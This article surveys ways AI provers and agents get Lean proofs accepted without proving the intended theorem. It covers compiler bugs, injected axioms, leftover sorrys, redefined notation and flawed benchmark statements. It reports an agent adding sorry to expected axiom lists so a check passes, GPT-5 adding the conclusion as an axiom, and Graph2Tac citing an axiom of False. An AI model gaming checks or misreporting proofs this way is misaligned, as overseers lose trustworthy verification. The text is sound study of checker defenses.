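An audit can cover only the proofs that developers publish. Yang and colleagues found that the "released proofs" of a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, were only the miniF2F problem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* avoided this problem by generating new proofs with the 8B version of Goedel-Prover-V2 and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover. It ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled and found no `sorryAx` in either model's proofs.

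ProofGate's abstract also gives a "misalignment" rate of 15.2%, which is the share of formal statements in DeepSeek's miniF2F test set that counted as mismatched with the informal problem. Yang and colleagues scored the matches with SBERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors. The rate is not a share of bad proofs, because a proof of a mismatched statement can still be valid. It is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert annotation in another study, ReForm, which is somewhat reassuring, but the experts and the software may have flagged different problems.

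### The Trail of Bits disclosure

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean 4.33.1 accepted it and showed the blue double check marks. The proof used `native_decide` and a bug in Lean's function for extracting substrings.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains the fault. For a one-byte piece at an enormous position far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, while `native_decide` "proved" that it contained text. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

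The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a memory-safety problem in the function about three hours after the report, and they made the compiled version agree with the definition five days after the report. Lean 4.34.0 has included both repairs since its first release candidate. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* lists them separately from that release's fixes for kernel soundness, and Trail of Bits also says that the kernel was not at fault.

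Researchers at Trail of Bits found the problem while testing a new code-review "skill" with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They were looking for bugs and had not asked the model to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The discovery is evidence that people using current models can find such faults, but it does not show that a prover in training has used one. An axiom check would also have caught the proof, because `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and a fourth with `_native` in its name. A harness that permitted compiled computation would have accepted the proof.

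An earlier disclosure, *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025), showed that the compiler and the kernel gave different values for the same 64-bit integer, which also led to a proof of False. Henrik Böving, who works on Lean, posted a fix within five hours. In July 2026, *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, a Lean analysis of a trading card game, still defended its use of `native_decide` on the grounds that nobody had reported such compiler bugs in practice. They had been reported for compiled arithmetic, though possibly not for the particular operations in the project.

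### Large computations and the case for permission

Böving gave the main argument for native_decide in *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025), a thread about replacing the tactic. Compiled code can be several orders of magnitude faster than step-by-step evaluation. Some proofs depend on a certificate showing that a large logical formula has no solution, and the certificate can run to hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. Writing out a trace of the computation for the kernel would not help, because the trace would be as hard for the kernel to check as the certificate.

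*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* proves that 23 is the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two 3×3 matrices whose entries are 0 or 1, with arithmetic modulo 2. The computation took about 478,000 hours of virtual processor time, or some 55 years on a single virtual processor. The paper lists the software a reader has to trust and describes it as a weaker basis than some earlier proofs have.

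In other projects, the obstacle to kernel checking is how the program is written. The trading card analysis uses `native_decide` directly in 145 of its 2,627 theorems because the kernel is slow to evaluate one function in the matrix calculations. The paper describes full kernel checking as demanding but feasible.

Mathlib does not accept proofs that use `native_decide`. Rothgang (2025), in *Linter for native_decide*, noted that Mathlib's automated checks did not yet enforce this rule and proposed one that would. Lean's kernel can handle some large computations without `native_decide`. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below $10^{14}$* (2026) tests the conjecture that no three consecutive whole numbers are all powerful (a number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice). The project split the range up to 10¹⁴ into 3,204 pieces and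 had the kernel evaluate a true-or-false certificate for each. A few general lemmas connect these certificates to the conjecture. The result depends on no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

Lean users disagree about the future of `native_decide`. Mirek Olšák argued in GasStationManager's thread that it should eventually become trusted, perhaps through a verified compiler. Böving did not want that, because developers would have to repair the proofs whenever they changed the compiler. He preferred a separate computation engine that people could trust. In *Trusting native_decide*, Voss (2025) asked how to make the tactic trustworthy. Rute suggested first removing the known faults, then using compiled results as provisional answers until somebody found an ordinary proof. He also proposed adding a tactic for common calculations and speeding up the kernel through formally verified improvements.

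Most proofs by current AI provers have little need for the speed of `native_decide`. GasStationManager observed that Kimina-Prover, Harmonic's Aristotle and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tend to use it for fairly small calculations, such as the base case of an argument. He wrote instructions for a Claude agent to replace each use with an ordinary proof, and tried them on Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a few Kimina proofs. All the attempts eventually succeeded, though some took a while. Kim Morrison wanted AI developers to turn the tactic off by default.

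Morrison's default seems right for training. A prover loses `native_decide` as a convenient way to do small calculations, but it cannot earn a reward from an undiscovered compiler bug. GasStationManager was less sure in May 2025 and thought it might be reasonable to allow the tactic from the start of training if the developers knew the risk. Allowing it is much easier to justify for a long computation in a research paper, where readers can see the extra axioms and decide whether to trust them.

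### Injected axioms and leftover sorrys

A prover can get a proof accepted without a compiler fault by citing an axiom that states the goal. A submission can declare such an axiom itself, and *AXLE* (2026), a paper on a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, gives this as one reason not to rely on compilation alone. The benchmark can also supply the axiom by accident, in a problem file or one of its imports. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend forbidding axioms in both places, and their audit flagged 199 in one benchmark, ProverBench.

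A leftover `sorry` creates the same loophole, because Lean adds the benchmark's unproved theorem to the environment and any code later in the file can cite it. If the harness keeps the original theorem and puts the model's attempt below it under another name, the model can "prove" the problem by citing the original. The model's proof contains no `sorry`, and Lean's warning appears only at the benchmark's copy, where the harness allows one. `#print axioms` would still list `sorryAx` for the new theorem.

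Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` for unsolved problems. Lean checks that the statement is well formed but does not add it to the environment, so other proofs cannot cite it. They warn that a prover trained by reinforcement learning could exploit a leftover `sorry`, but they do not report a case of it.

### Graph2Tac and an axiom of False

One recorded case of a prover exploiting an axiom in a library involves an older kind of system. In *Graph2Tac*, Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues (2024) built a prover for Coq, another proof assistant. It was a graph neural network, which reads definitions and proof states as networks of connected symbols, not a language model. It learned to predict the next tactic from existing proofs, without reinforcement learning. They tested it on packages of theorems it had not seen in training.

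After the tests, Blaauwbroek and colleagues discovered that three of the test packages contained axioms that make the logic inconsistent. The package tlc had an axiom called `skip_axiom`, which states False. Developers use such axioms to skip proofs while they work, and don't intend them to be used in finished theorems. The main version of Graph2Tac used `skip_axiom` to solve 192 of 500 test theorems from tlc (38.4%), with five minutes allowed for each. The researchers removed tlc from their main results. In the other two packages, the same version misused axioms in only 9 and 3 theorems.

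A second version of Graph2Tac, which could also see the names of definitions, used `skip_axiom` only 5 times. The training data may explain the difference, because it included a package with its own axiom of False. The main version ignored names and computed its representation of a definition from the definition's structure alone. Two axioms that both state False have the same structure, so the network probably represented `skip_axiom` like the axiom it had seen in training. If so, the prover was applying a pattern learned from human-written proofs. This kind of exploit therefore does not require reinforcement learning, although a reward for each accepted proof would presumably strengthen it.

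### An agent that edited the axiom check

A prompted agent can also change the list of axioms that the harness expects. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents formalized part of a major result in quantum complexity theory. An automated check compared each main theorem's axioms with an expected list. During a repair session, the check failed because a lemma was incomplete, and an agent added `sorry` to two of the expected lists to make the check pass. An audit detected the edit fourteen minutes later. A subsequent change restored the lists and proved the lemma. The project recorded no other instance of an agent relaxing these lists.

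This is more direct evidence of shortcut-taking than the Kimina proofs, because the agent altered the test instead of using a tactic the rules allowed. But it is a single event in a long project, and the agent may have treated the expected list as another file to update.

The same project ran into a limit of axiom checks. At one stage its developers turned an unproved premise into an explicit hypothesis of a theorem. `#print axioms` does not report hypotheses, since they are part of the theorem's statement. The theorem could therefore pass an axiom check while proving less than the original goal. The project relied on other checks and on mathematical review to catch such assumptions.

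## Lean theorem statements that were redefined, edited or already wrong

A proof can pass the kernel's check, use only the three standard axioms and still establish the wrong theorem. Comparing the compiled theorem with a trusted copy can detect whether the submission changed the statement's meaning, but not whether the benchmark's original statement was wrong, because the trusted copy contains the same mistake.

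### Addition redefined as multiplication

The meaning of a line of Lean depends on the definitions above it, so a submission that can add lines above a theorem can change what the theorem means without editing its text. Rute (2025) showed this in *A better Lean checker* with the theorem 1 + 0 = 0. The plus sign in Lean works for natural numbers, matrices and many other types, and for each type Lean looks up an instance, a declaration that defines addition for that type. Rute's file begins with a new instance that defines addition of natural numbers as multiplication. Lean tries recently declared instances first, so it interprets 1 + 0 as 1 × 0, which equals 0, and the theorem has a one-word proof.

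The usual checks don't reveal that an instance has redefined `+` as multiplication. `lake build` and lean4checker pass because the kernel receives a correct proof of 1 × 0 = 0. `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual because the proof needs no extra axiom. `#check` and `#print`, which display a theorem's statement, show the false equation 1 + 0 = 0 because Lean stores the instance as a hidden argument of the plus sign and normally omits it when printing.

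David Xu posted a different version in Jiang's thread. His file defines new syntax that makes `Real.sqrt`, Lean's name for the square root, mean `id`, the function that returns its input unchanged, and then proves that √2 = 2. GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on it with a reference file containing the same theorem and a `sorry`. The tool rejected the submission because its compiled statement was `2 = id 2`. Xu's redefinition is easier for a person to catch than Rute's because it shows up in the printed statement.

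A submission can also add assumptions from outside the theorem. Lean's `variable` command declares objects and hypotheses that Lean can attach to later theorems, so a contradiction declared this way may become a hypothesis of a theorem whose text never mentions it.

### Whether models have done this

Rute and Xu wrote these files by hand to show what Lean's tools miss, so the files are not evidence that any prover has used the loophole.

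A model can use the loophole only if the harness lets it write something above the theorem. In Jiang's thread, Frederick Pu wanted Lean to block redefined notation, because combinatorics tasks would let models change the code before the theorem. Leni Aniva asked why this would matter if a language model had not written the statement. The replies mentioned tasks in which the model can write statements itself, and provers that write their own lemmas before the main proof. If a harness pastes the model's proof under a fixed header and statement, the model can't add a new instance above the theorem.

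In December 2025, Rute wrote in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that AI systems had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look believable. His examples ranged from soundness bugs to inconsistent variables placed before a theorem. His claim that such exploits were rare was an experienced user's impression, not a count, and a redefined instance would be easy to overlook in casual use. The agent that added `sorry` to its project's expected axiom lists did something similar to editing a statement, but it changed the list used by the check and not the theorem.

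Rute had been more worried in May, just after the DeepSeek discovery. DeepSeek's provers had made theorems vanish with everyday tactics, whereas Lean users had generally assumed that a theorem could vanish or change meaning only if somebody put special code in front of it. He asked what would happen if the next bug turned a theorem into a different one instead of dropping it, and if a powerful tactic triggered the bug, so that a short proof looked normal.

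A prover learning by trial and error in training is probably less likely to redefine addition than to use `apply?`. When a proof is stuck, there is an ordinary reason to try `apply?` but hardly any reason to change what the plus sign means. Agents that work on whole projects, however, routinely edit definitions for good reasons, and some of those edits will make a later theorem easier.

Some tasks require the submission to fill in a definition. A competition problem may ask for all numbers with a certain property, and the Lean file has one gap for the answer and another for the proof that it is correct. A submission could define the answer as "the set of all numbers with that property", which makes the theorem true by definition without solving the problem. Rute listed such tasks among the harder cases for a checker, because the theorem's meaning is supposed to depend on what the solver writes.

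### Contradictory hypotheses in a CombiBench problem

Provers have had more success exploiting mistakes that were already in the statement. Several examples come from *CombiBench* (Liu, 2025), a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems from the team behind Kimina-Prover. When the team announced it on the Lean forum, Bhavik Mehta looked at three problems and found obvious mistakes in two. Zhengying Liu, a member of the team, replied that at least two reviewers had checked every problem before release.

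The mistakes can be hard to see. Joseph Myers, who has worked as a coordinator at the International Mathematical Olympiad, found three problems that used the wrong notion of distance. One has a rule about points with whole-number coordinates that lie √5 apart. By default, Lean's library defines the distance between two pairs of real numbers as the larger of the two coordinate differences. When the coordinates are whole numbers, this distance is too, so no two points are √5 apart and the rule has no effect.

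The problem that a prover exploited is imosl_2011_c6, from the 2011 Olympiad shortlist. It concerns an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, where N > 2ⁿ for some positive integer n. A finite word U is called ubiquitous if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word, and the task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words. The early CombiBench version expressed "minimal period N" with two hypotheses about the infinite word W:

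```
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The first line requires N to be a period of W. The second was meant to rule out any shorter period, but N' ranges over the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain how a contradiction follows:

1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2. N is larger than 2ⁿ, so N is at least 3.
2. In particular 0 < N, so `hW'` applies to N' = 0 and implies that 0 is not a period of W.
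3. But 0 is a period of W if W(z + 0) = W(z) at every position z, and that holds for any word at all.
4. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from them.

The resulting proof is unrelated to ubiquitous words. Changing the condition to 0 < N' < N removes the contradiction, and CombiBench has since corrected the problem.

In August 2025 Rute reported in Jiang's thread that DeepSeek's revised paper presents this problem as one where its model exploited inconsistent hypotheses. The model is a prover trained by reinforcement learning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that follows the steps above, possibly the same one, but do not name the model. DeepSeek's original paper had claimed only 12 solved CombiBench problems, so even one problem with inconsistent hypotheses matters to the total.

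### Erdős problem 124

A theorem can also have consistent hypotheses but a conclusion that is too weak. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which volunteers and AI developers have been translating into Lean. Boris Alexeev built a pipeline in which ChatGPT explained existing proofs and Harmonic's prover Aristotle turned them into Lean. By December 2025, the pipeline had produced formal solutions to about ten problems with little human help.

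The AI system Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124 on its own with a valid proof, but the formal statement it proved was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed the error in the statement until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Rute's December post called for "challenge files", trusted Lean statements of well-known open problems that anyone claiming a solution would have to match. He conceded that these statements could themselves be misformalized. This happened with Problem 124, a problem that people care about.

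Provers can also help find errors in theorem statements. Work on the Erdős problems exposed a missing hypothesis in Problem 56 and, in Problem 480, a condition that required m, rather than n, to be nonzero. A surprisingly short proof of an open problem is a reason to reread the statement, and the proof will usually show which part to check.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such defects in five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, which DeepSeek published with its prover. Most exist in several corrected or converted versions. The audit covered 13 versions containing 10,318 statements, counting each copy of a problem separately.

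The checkers are Lean programs that examine a statement after Lean has translated it into its core language. Many of them look for operations that have a different value in ordinary mathematics than in Lean, or are undefined there. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, any number divided by 0 is 0, and the square root of a negative real number is 0. When a checker finds a division a / b, it tries to prove from the other hypotheses that b is not 0, and reports the division only if it can't.

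One statement in the paper defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for a day t from 1 to 6 and asks when P is 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where 4 − 24 is 0, so P is 180 on day 2. The claim that P is 160 exactly when t = 2 is therefore false in Lean, and no prover can earn credit for it.

Other checkers look for statements that are definitely broken. One tries small values in search of a counterexample, another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, and a third flags declared axioms. The audit produced 4,833 findings, of which Ammanamanchi and colleagues count 398 as mechanically certified. Some of the variants compare as follows:

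| Variant | Statements | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 port | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, later version of that port | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

These numbers are not error rates. The total of 398 includes repeated copies of some problems, and half of it is the 199 axiom findings in ProverBench. An axiom is harmful because a prover can cite it without proving it, but it may still be true. The paper's example, that −1 < −a/(1 + a) whenever a > −1, is true.

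The uncertified findings are warnings, and some are false alarms. The researchers labeled a sample of 55 from ProverBench by hand and found that 42 were real and 13 had a safeguard that the checker had missed. The later version of the miniF2F port has more findings than the earlier one but fewer than half as many certified defects, so the raw count of findings is a poor guide to the number of defects.

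A benchmark with few certified defects can still be unsound. CombiBench has only one, although its first readers found several mistakes within hours. A checker that looks for zero denominators will not detect a wrong notion of distance or a missing half of the question. For example, one Olympiad problem in miniF2F requires a proof of an inequality and the cases of equality, but several Lean versions require only the inequality. A ProofNet exercise requires a certain kind of subgroup for some prime p that divides the size of a group. Its Lean version omits the requirement that p be prime, so p = 1 gives a trivial solution.

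Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using language models to find such mismatches. They took 92 problems, most with known errors from community reports and corrected editions, and asked the models six questions about each, one per type of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.2 found 91%, with 24% of its flags correct. This is accurate enough to select statements for a person to reread, but not to replace that person. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

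When a language model translating a problem into Lean mistypes a variable's name, Lean's auto-implicit feature may silently treat the misspelling as a new variable. The file still compiles, but the theorem is now about something else. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching the feature off, so that Lean reports the undeclared name as an error. In a checklist for AI researchers, Rute also recommends that a benchmark's makers run a strong prover on their own problems before release, looking for statements it can disprove and for hypotheses from which it can derive a contradiction. This check would have caught imosl_2011_c6, but not necessarily Erdős 124, because a weak statement can be true and have consistent hypotheses.

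### Why defects can raise or lower a score

A false statement lowers scores because it counts toward the total and nobody can prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified defects, corrected them by hand and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, the 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 3 and the 8B version of Kimina-Prover solved 2, which shows that the provers could solve a few of the problems once they were stated correctly. Twenty problems are too few to estimate how much correcting a whole benchmark would change its scores.

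Weak statements and contradictory hypotheses raise provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that their provers did worse on ProofNet's weakened statements after the corrected edition repaired them. Correcting two PutnamBench statements lowered DeepSeek's result from 49 to 47.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a prover would solve a share p of the problems if all of them were stated correctly. Let a share f of the statements be false, and let a share w be so weak that any prover can solve them. If the defects are spread evenly over easy and hard problems, the reported score is

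(1 − f − w)p + w = p + w(1 − p) − fp.

The term w(1 − p) is the unearned credit and fp is the lost credit. With 10% of the statements false and 10% trivially weak, the scores come out like this:

| True ability p | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |

The same defects nearly double the weakest prover's score, cancel out for provers in the middle and lower the strongest prover's score by 8 points, so the provers look more alike than they are. In Jiang's thread, Myers said that false statements hardly matter when a prover solves 49 problems out of 657, but matter a great deal once provers solve 80% or 90%. In his experience, an error rate of 10% in the statements is fairly good for a benchmark.

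### Is it cheating to prove the statement as given?

Redefining addition is cheating because it replaces the problem with another one, even if the change was unintentional. Proving imosl_2011_c6 from its contradictory hypotheses is different because the prover left the statement unchanged. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, and a mathematician given only the Lean text could legitimately have submitted the same one. If a prover receives only a formal statement, its task is to prove that statement as written.

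The main counterargument is that people read a benchmark score as a measure of mathematical ability. A proof from contradictory hypotheses shows that the prover can spot a contradiction, which is a useful skill but not the one that a problem about periodic words was meant to test. This is a good reason to withhold credit but a weaker reason to blame the prover, particularly one trained to return a Lean proof and given no way to report that the problem looks wrong.

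The answer changes somewhat if the system also had the English problem, because a prompted agent that notices a mismatch, proves the easy version and announces that it has solved the original has misled its user, even though its proof is correct. The printed proof of imosl_2011_c6 includes comments that the hypotheses conflict. The researchers may have added these comments for the paper, but if the model wrote them, it had identified the defect and recorded it where a reader could find it.

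For scoring, treating all provers alike matters more than assigning blame for a faulty statement. A benchmark's maintainers can correct the statement and let every prover try again, as they did for DeepSeek's two PutnamBench problems, or remove it from everyone's total. Both are hard when papers do not record which version of the benchmark they used. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that papers using miniF2F often omit this, which makes it difficult to tell whether two published scores refer to the same set of problems.

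## When the model writes the formal statement itself

In most of the cases so far, the model received a formal statement to prove. If a task starts from English, the model also has to write the Lean statement, and the harness has no reference statement to compare it with. The model could then translate a hard problem into an easier one and give a valid proof of that.

### An experiment with 303 logic problems

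*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether prompted models do this. It tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two general-purpose reasoning models from 2025, on 303 short logic problems, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives some premises in English, and the model has to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain.

The premises become axioms in Lean. Suppose a problem says that Rex is a dog and that all dogs bark, and asks whether Rex barks. After declaring the vocabulary, a faithful solution could read:

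```
axiom p1 : Dog rex
axiom p2 : ∀ x : Animal, Dog x → Barks x
theorem goal : Barks rex := p2 rex p1
```

An unfaithful solution could add the axiom `Barks rex` and cite it. A rule that allows only Lean's three standard axioms would not help, because it would also reject the faithful solution.

Kim and colleagues call it "formalization gaming" when an unfaithful translation lets a proof compile that a faithful one would not have allowed. Their definition does not require intent. In their main set-up, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together, and had up to three attempts if Lean reported errors. There were three settings:

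- **Baseline:** the model chose its own answer and could say "Uncertain".
- **Directed:** the prompt asked for a proof of a given answer, True in one run and False in another, and the model could report failure.
- **Nudged:** the same, with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and without the worked example of reporting failure.

Between 87% and 99% of the files compiled, but a file that declares the premises and proves nothing also compiles, and the prompt's own example of an "Uncertain" answer was such a file. The answers are more informative than the compilation rate. The models answered "Uncertain" on 27% to 43% of the baseline problems, and 94% to 98% of their True or False answers were correct.

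### Wrong answers and contradictory proofs

Kim and colleagues looked for proofs of a wrong answer, and for problems where a model proved both True and False in separate runs. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the axioms in the flagged proofs with the English premises. It classified 124 wrong answers:

| Setting | Faithful translation | Unfaithful translation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31 | 4 |
| Directed | 32 | 8 |
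| Nudged | 32 | 17 |

A valid proof from a faithful translation should not give a wrong answer, so in the 95 faithful cases either the dataset was at fault, the model's answer did not match its proof, or the judge missed a mistranslation. The dataset is probably to blame for some of them. The researchers found eight faulty problems in FOLIO, seven of which had contradictory premises. One of these problems states both that James works in the lab and that he does not.

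Unfaithful cases roughly doubled from Directed to Nudged, so the hint may have had some effect, although the counts are small. The most common error, in 11 of the 29 cases, was adding a common-sense fact that the premises did not contain. Only two proofs assumed the conclusion.

In FOLIO, each model proved both answers for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the setting. After the researchers removed the faulty problems, 0 to 4 remained. The contradictory proofs in Multi-LogiEval came from ambiguous questions, flipped negations and unfaithful translations. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming when the model wrote everything together.

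### Separating the translation from the proof

In a second set-up, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It then received this file with an instruction to replace the `sorry` without changing the axioms or the theorem. But the model returned a complete new file, so it could still change them by ignoring the instruction.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. Two of these involved faulty problems. Of the other 105, 59 assumed the conclusion itself, 17 added common-sense facts, 13 added invented facts and 12 introduced a contradiction. GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mostly when it was stuck. On the 73 problems where it added them in some runs but not in others, it needed an average of 2.06 attempts in runs with added axioms and 1.31 in runs without them.

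DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms only twice, but it made errors in the original translation. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as winning the most medals at the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

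GPT-5 translated the same premise faithfully, then added the conclusion as an axiom in the second stage. Its proof compiled, but its final answer was "Uncertain". A harness that checked only whether the proof compiled would have accepted it.

Comparing the two files exposed GPT-5's extra axiom, but none of the checks caught DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation. The answer agreed with the dataset, the axioms stayed the same between stages, and the AI judge missed the error. This seriously limits the experiment because a model that works out the right answer informally can write axioms that produce it and leave little evidence of having done so. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's classifications by hand and found six missed errors and some false alarms.

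### What the result says about trained models

The experiment is decent evidence that these two models usually took an honest way to give up when offered one. It used short problems and fairly mild pressure, and newer models may behave differently. It is much weaker evidence about a model trained with Lean's acceptance as the reward, because nothing in the experiment rewarded a proof for compiling.

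Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem whose conclusion does not follow from the premises. It answers "Uncertain" 98 times and assumes the conclusion twice. If the harness rewards only compiled proofs, only the two bad proofs are rewarded, and expert iteration would add both to the training data. GPT-5 added axioms in about 12% of its second-stage attempts without any such reward, so examples to reinforce could appear fairly quickly in a training run. The experiment did not test whether the behavior would then spread to other problems.

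Rewarding correct answers, including "Uncertain", would remove some of this incentive. But it would not have caught the mistranslated Olympics premise, and it can't be done for research problems, which have no answer key.

### Other ways to check a translation

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* proposes a test that needs no reference statement. A model formalizes a text, translates the result back into English and formalizes it again, and a formal tool checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The paper applies the test to two Texas legal codes. A mismatch shows that at least one step went wrong, but the test can miss errors in the first formalization. If that formalization drops a condition, an accurate translation back into English will omit it too, and the two formal versions will still agree.

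Unstated assumptions are also a problem in legal reasoning. *Know Your Limits* tested language models on real contracts and found that the models often relied on assumptions that were not in the text.

In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon found serious problems. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. This is one reader's assessment of one book, but it suggests that the AI judges missed many errors.

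### Papers whose Lean code proves something else

Readers of AI-generated research have to make the same comparison between English and Lean. On Xena, Kevin Buzzard counted about 38 OpenAI results whose Lean code does not state the main theorem, or 13% of the OpenAI results with Lean code. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but which is not the full conjecture.

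These gaps are not exploits, because OpenAI never claimed full coverage. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the proofs but people still need to verify that the statements are faithful.

### The cost of reading definitions

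Checking what a formal theorem means can take far longer than checking that it has the right name and general form, which may take a minute. The classification of finite simple groups is an example. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, the theorem sorts the finite simple groups into four kinds: the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, the alternating groups, the groups of Lie type and the 26 sporadic groups.

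The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip nearly all of this code. The theorem's statement takes about five lines, but each uses terms that other files define. Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups, for example. By Buzzard's count, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines, and a reader has to find the roughly 5,600 relevant ones.

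Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If Axiom had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and the agents could not have proved it.

This argument works only for mistakes that make the theorem false. If one of the classes is too broad, or the definition of "simple" excludes groups it should include, the theorem becomes easier and the proof can still succeed. Proving further facts about the groups on the list would catch some of these errors. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, proves their sizes, and proves that they are simple. To test Axiom's definitions with these results, somebody would have to prove that the two projects define the same groups.

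An open conjecture has no proof to provide this kind of evidence. Buzzard's other example is the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A proposed Lean statement of it relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Errors in such definitions can also spread to later work that uses them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

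### The Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that solutions to the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where they break down, in finite time. OpenAI published an English proof and a Lean formalization. Formalizing the proof and verifying the result took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

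Some mathematicians objected that OpenAI had solved the less interesting version of the problem. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof uses a specially constructed external force, while most experts wanted an answer without one. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without such a force. But the official problem statement, written in 2000, explicitly allows a force, so this was not a translation error. It is closer to a weak specification in English, because the official wording required less than many experts wanted.

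Bastounis and colleagues object that an AI system may change an English argument to make it compile. Their objection concerns OpenAI's English proof, not the theorem. In one lemma, for example, an estimate needs four extra derivatives in the English version and five in the Lean version. They also argue that no AI system can translate faithfully in every case, because it would sometimes have to settle an undecidable question about whether an object in the text exists.

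Their example defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every natural number, no such n exists, so r is undefined and the English sentence refers to a number that doesn't exist. But the Lean function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean takes r to be 1 and accepts the identity.

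The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with at least nine unknowns besides n, whether n exists, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). A more general version produces even harder questions.

This result rules out a single procedure that answers correctly for every case in an infinite family. It has little bearing on whether someone can check one particular statement. Likewise, the halting problem is undecidable in general, but programmers routinely prove that individual programs stop. In the example that Bastounis and colleagues write out in Lean, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so a reader can see at once that the required n does not exist.

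The theorem also assumes that the translator must always either translate a statement or declare translation impossible. A more cautious system could require a proof that n exists before using it, and report "unknown" when it cannot find one. Buzzard wrote on the Lean community's chat forum in December 2025 that, with enough effort, Lean could express everything in his papers. This suggests that the difficulty of translating ordinary mathematics is mostly the work involved, though an AI system might still translate it unfaithfully.

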